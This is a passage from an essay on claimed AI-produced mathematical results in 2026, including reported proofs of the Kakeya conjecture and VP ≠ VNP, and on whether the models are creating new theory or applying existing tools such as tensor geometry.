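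Several of the claims since August are general theorems. In its announcement of 26 October, OpenAI said it had proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, while people had proved it only up to dimension three. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. In the plane, such a set can have zero area, but the conjecture says it must still be two-dimensional in a precise sense, and the same pattern holds in higher dimensions. No example could prove this, because the conjecture is about every Kakeya set. The October collection also includes a claimed proof of another universal statement, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2.

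The clearest case came on 23 November, when OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two expressions that look almost the same. For the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants are easy to compute even for large matrices, and a 20 × 20 matrix takes only a few thousand operations. Computing the permanent of a matrix that size from the definition requires adding more than two quintillion products. There are shortcuts, but the work in every known general method grows exponentially. Valiant's conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, implies that no efficient method exists.

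A proof that VP ≠ VNP has to rule out every possible method, so finding an object by trial and error can't prove it. OpenAI and Anthropic both released Lean proofs. Root.cz, a Czech technology site, reported that Anthropic's had passed three independently written checking programs, but it found no record of a complete review by mathematicians (*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

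If these proofs hold up, Gowers's pattern was a feature of the models of summer 2026 or of the results that people noticed first. The models still produce examples, though. OpenAI's October announcement also included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem, so disproving it means finding faster algorithms. The day after the VP ≠ VNP papers, the company claimed a faster method for the Fourier transform and a proof that no method within a certain class is faster. The method is an example, while the proof establishes a universal statement. Sorting all 372 groups in the October collection this way would test the pattern better than another list of famous results.

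### Conjectures and definitions

The evidence that models choose good questions is indirect. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions its model answered in October, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had come up with the questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model was making conjectures as well as settling them, but it may have picked very specific questions because it could answer them.

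Finding links between existing ideas is another part of theory-building. One author who replied to De Bie said that AI had found a connection between their PhD thesis and another of their papers, which they hadn't noticed. That is a small discovery, but the author was the person best placed to make it.

The work behind the November results is the most interesting candidate for a new theory. Besides its claim about the Fourier transform, OpenAI said it had settled how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices must grow with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and the company's paper gives the best possible exponent as exactly 2.25. According to Root.cz, many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Root.cz concludes that AI is apparently creating new general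 tools as well as solving separate problems.

It is too early to tell whether that is right. Mathematicians have studied matrix multiplication through tensors since Volker Strassen's work around 1970, and they have long used geometry to attack Valiant's conjecture, so the models may have applied an existing theory unusually well. To find out, someone would have to identify which definitions, if any, are new and check whether the proofs depend on them. By December the papers had been public for only a few weeks, too short a time to see whether other people could use any new definitions in their own problems.

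Some mathematicians doubt that the current way of releasing results encourages this kind of work. In *Slopocalypse*, his post on the October collection, Woit argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, which is only a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this by collecting as much of the credit as it could. His objection would apply less to the November papers if their shared framework proves to be new, because other researchers could then learn the framework and judge it by what they managed to prove with it.
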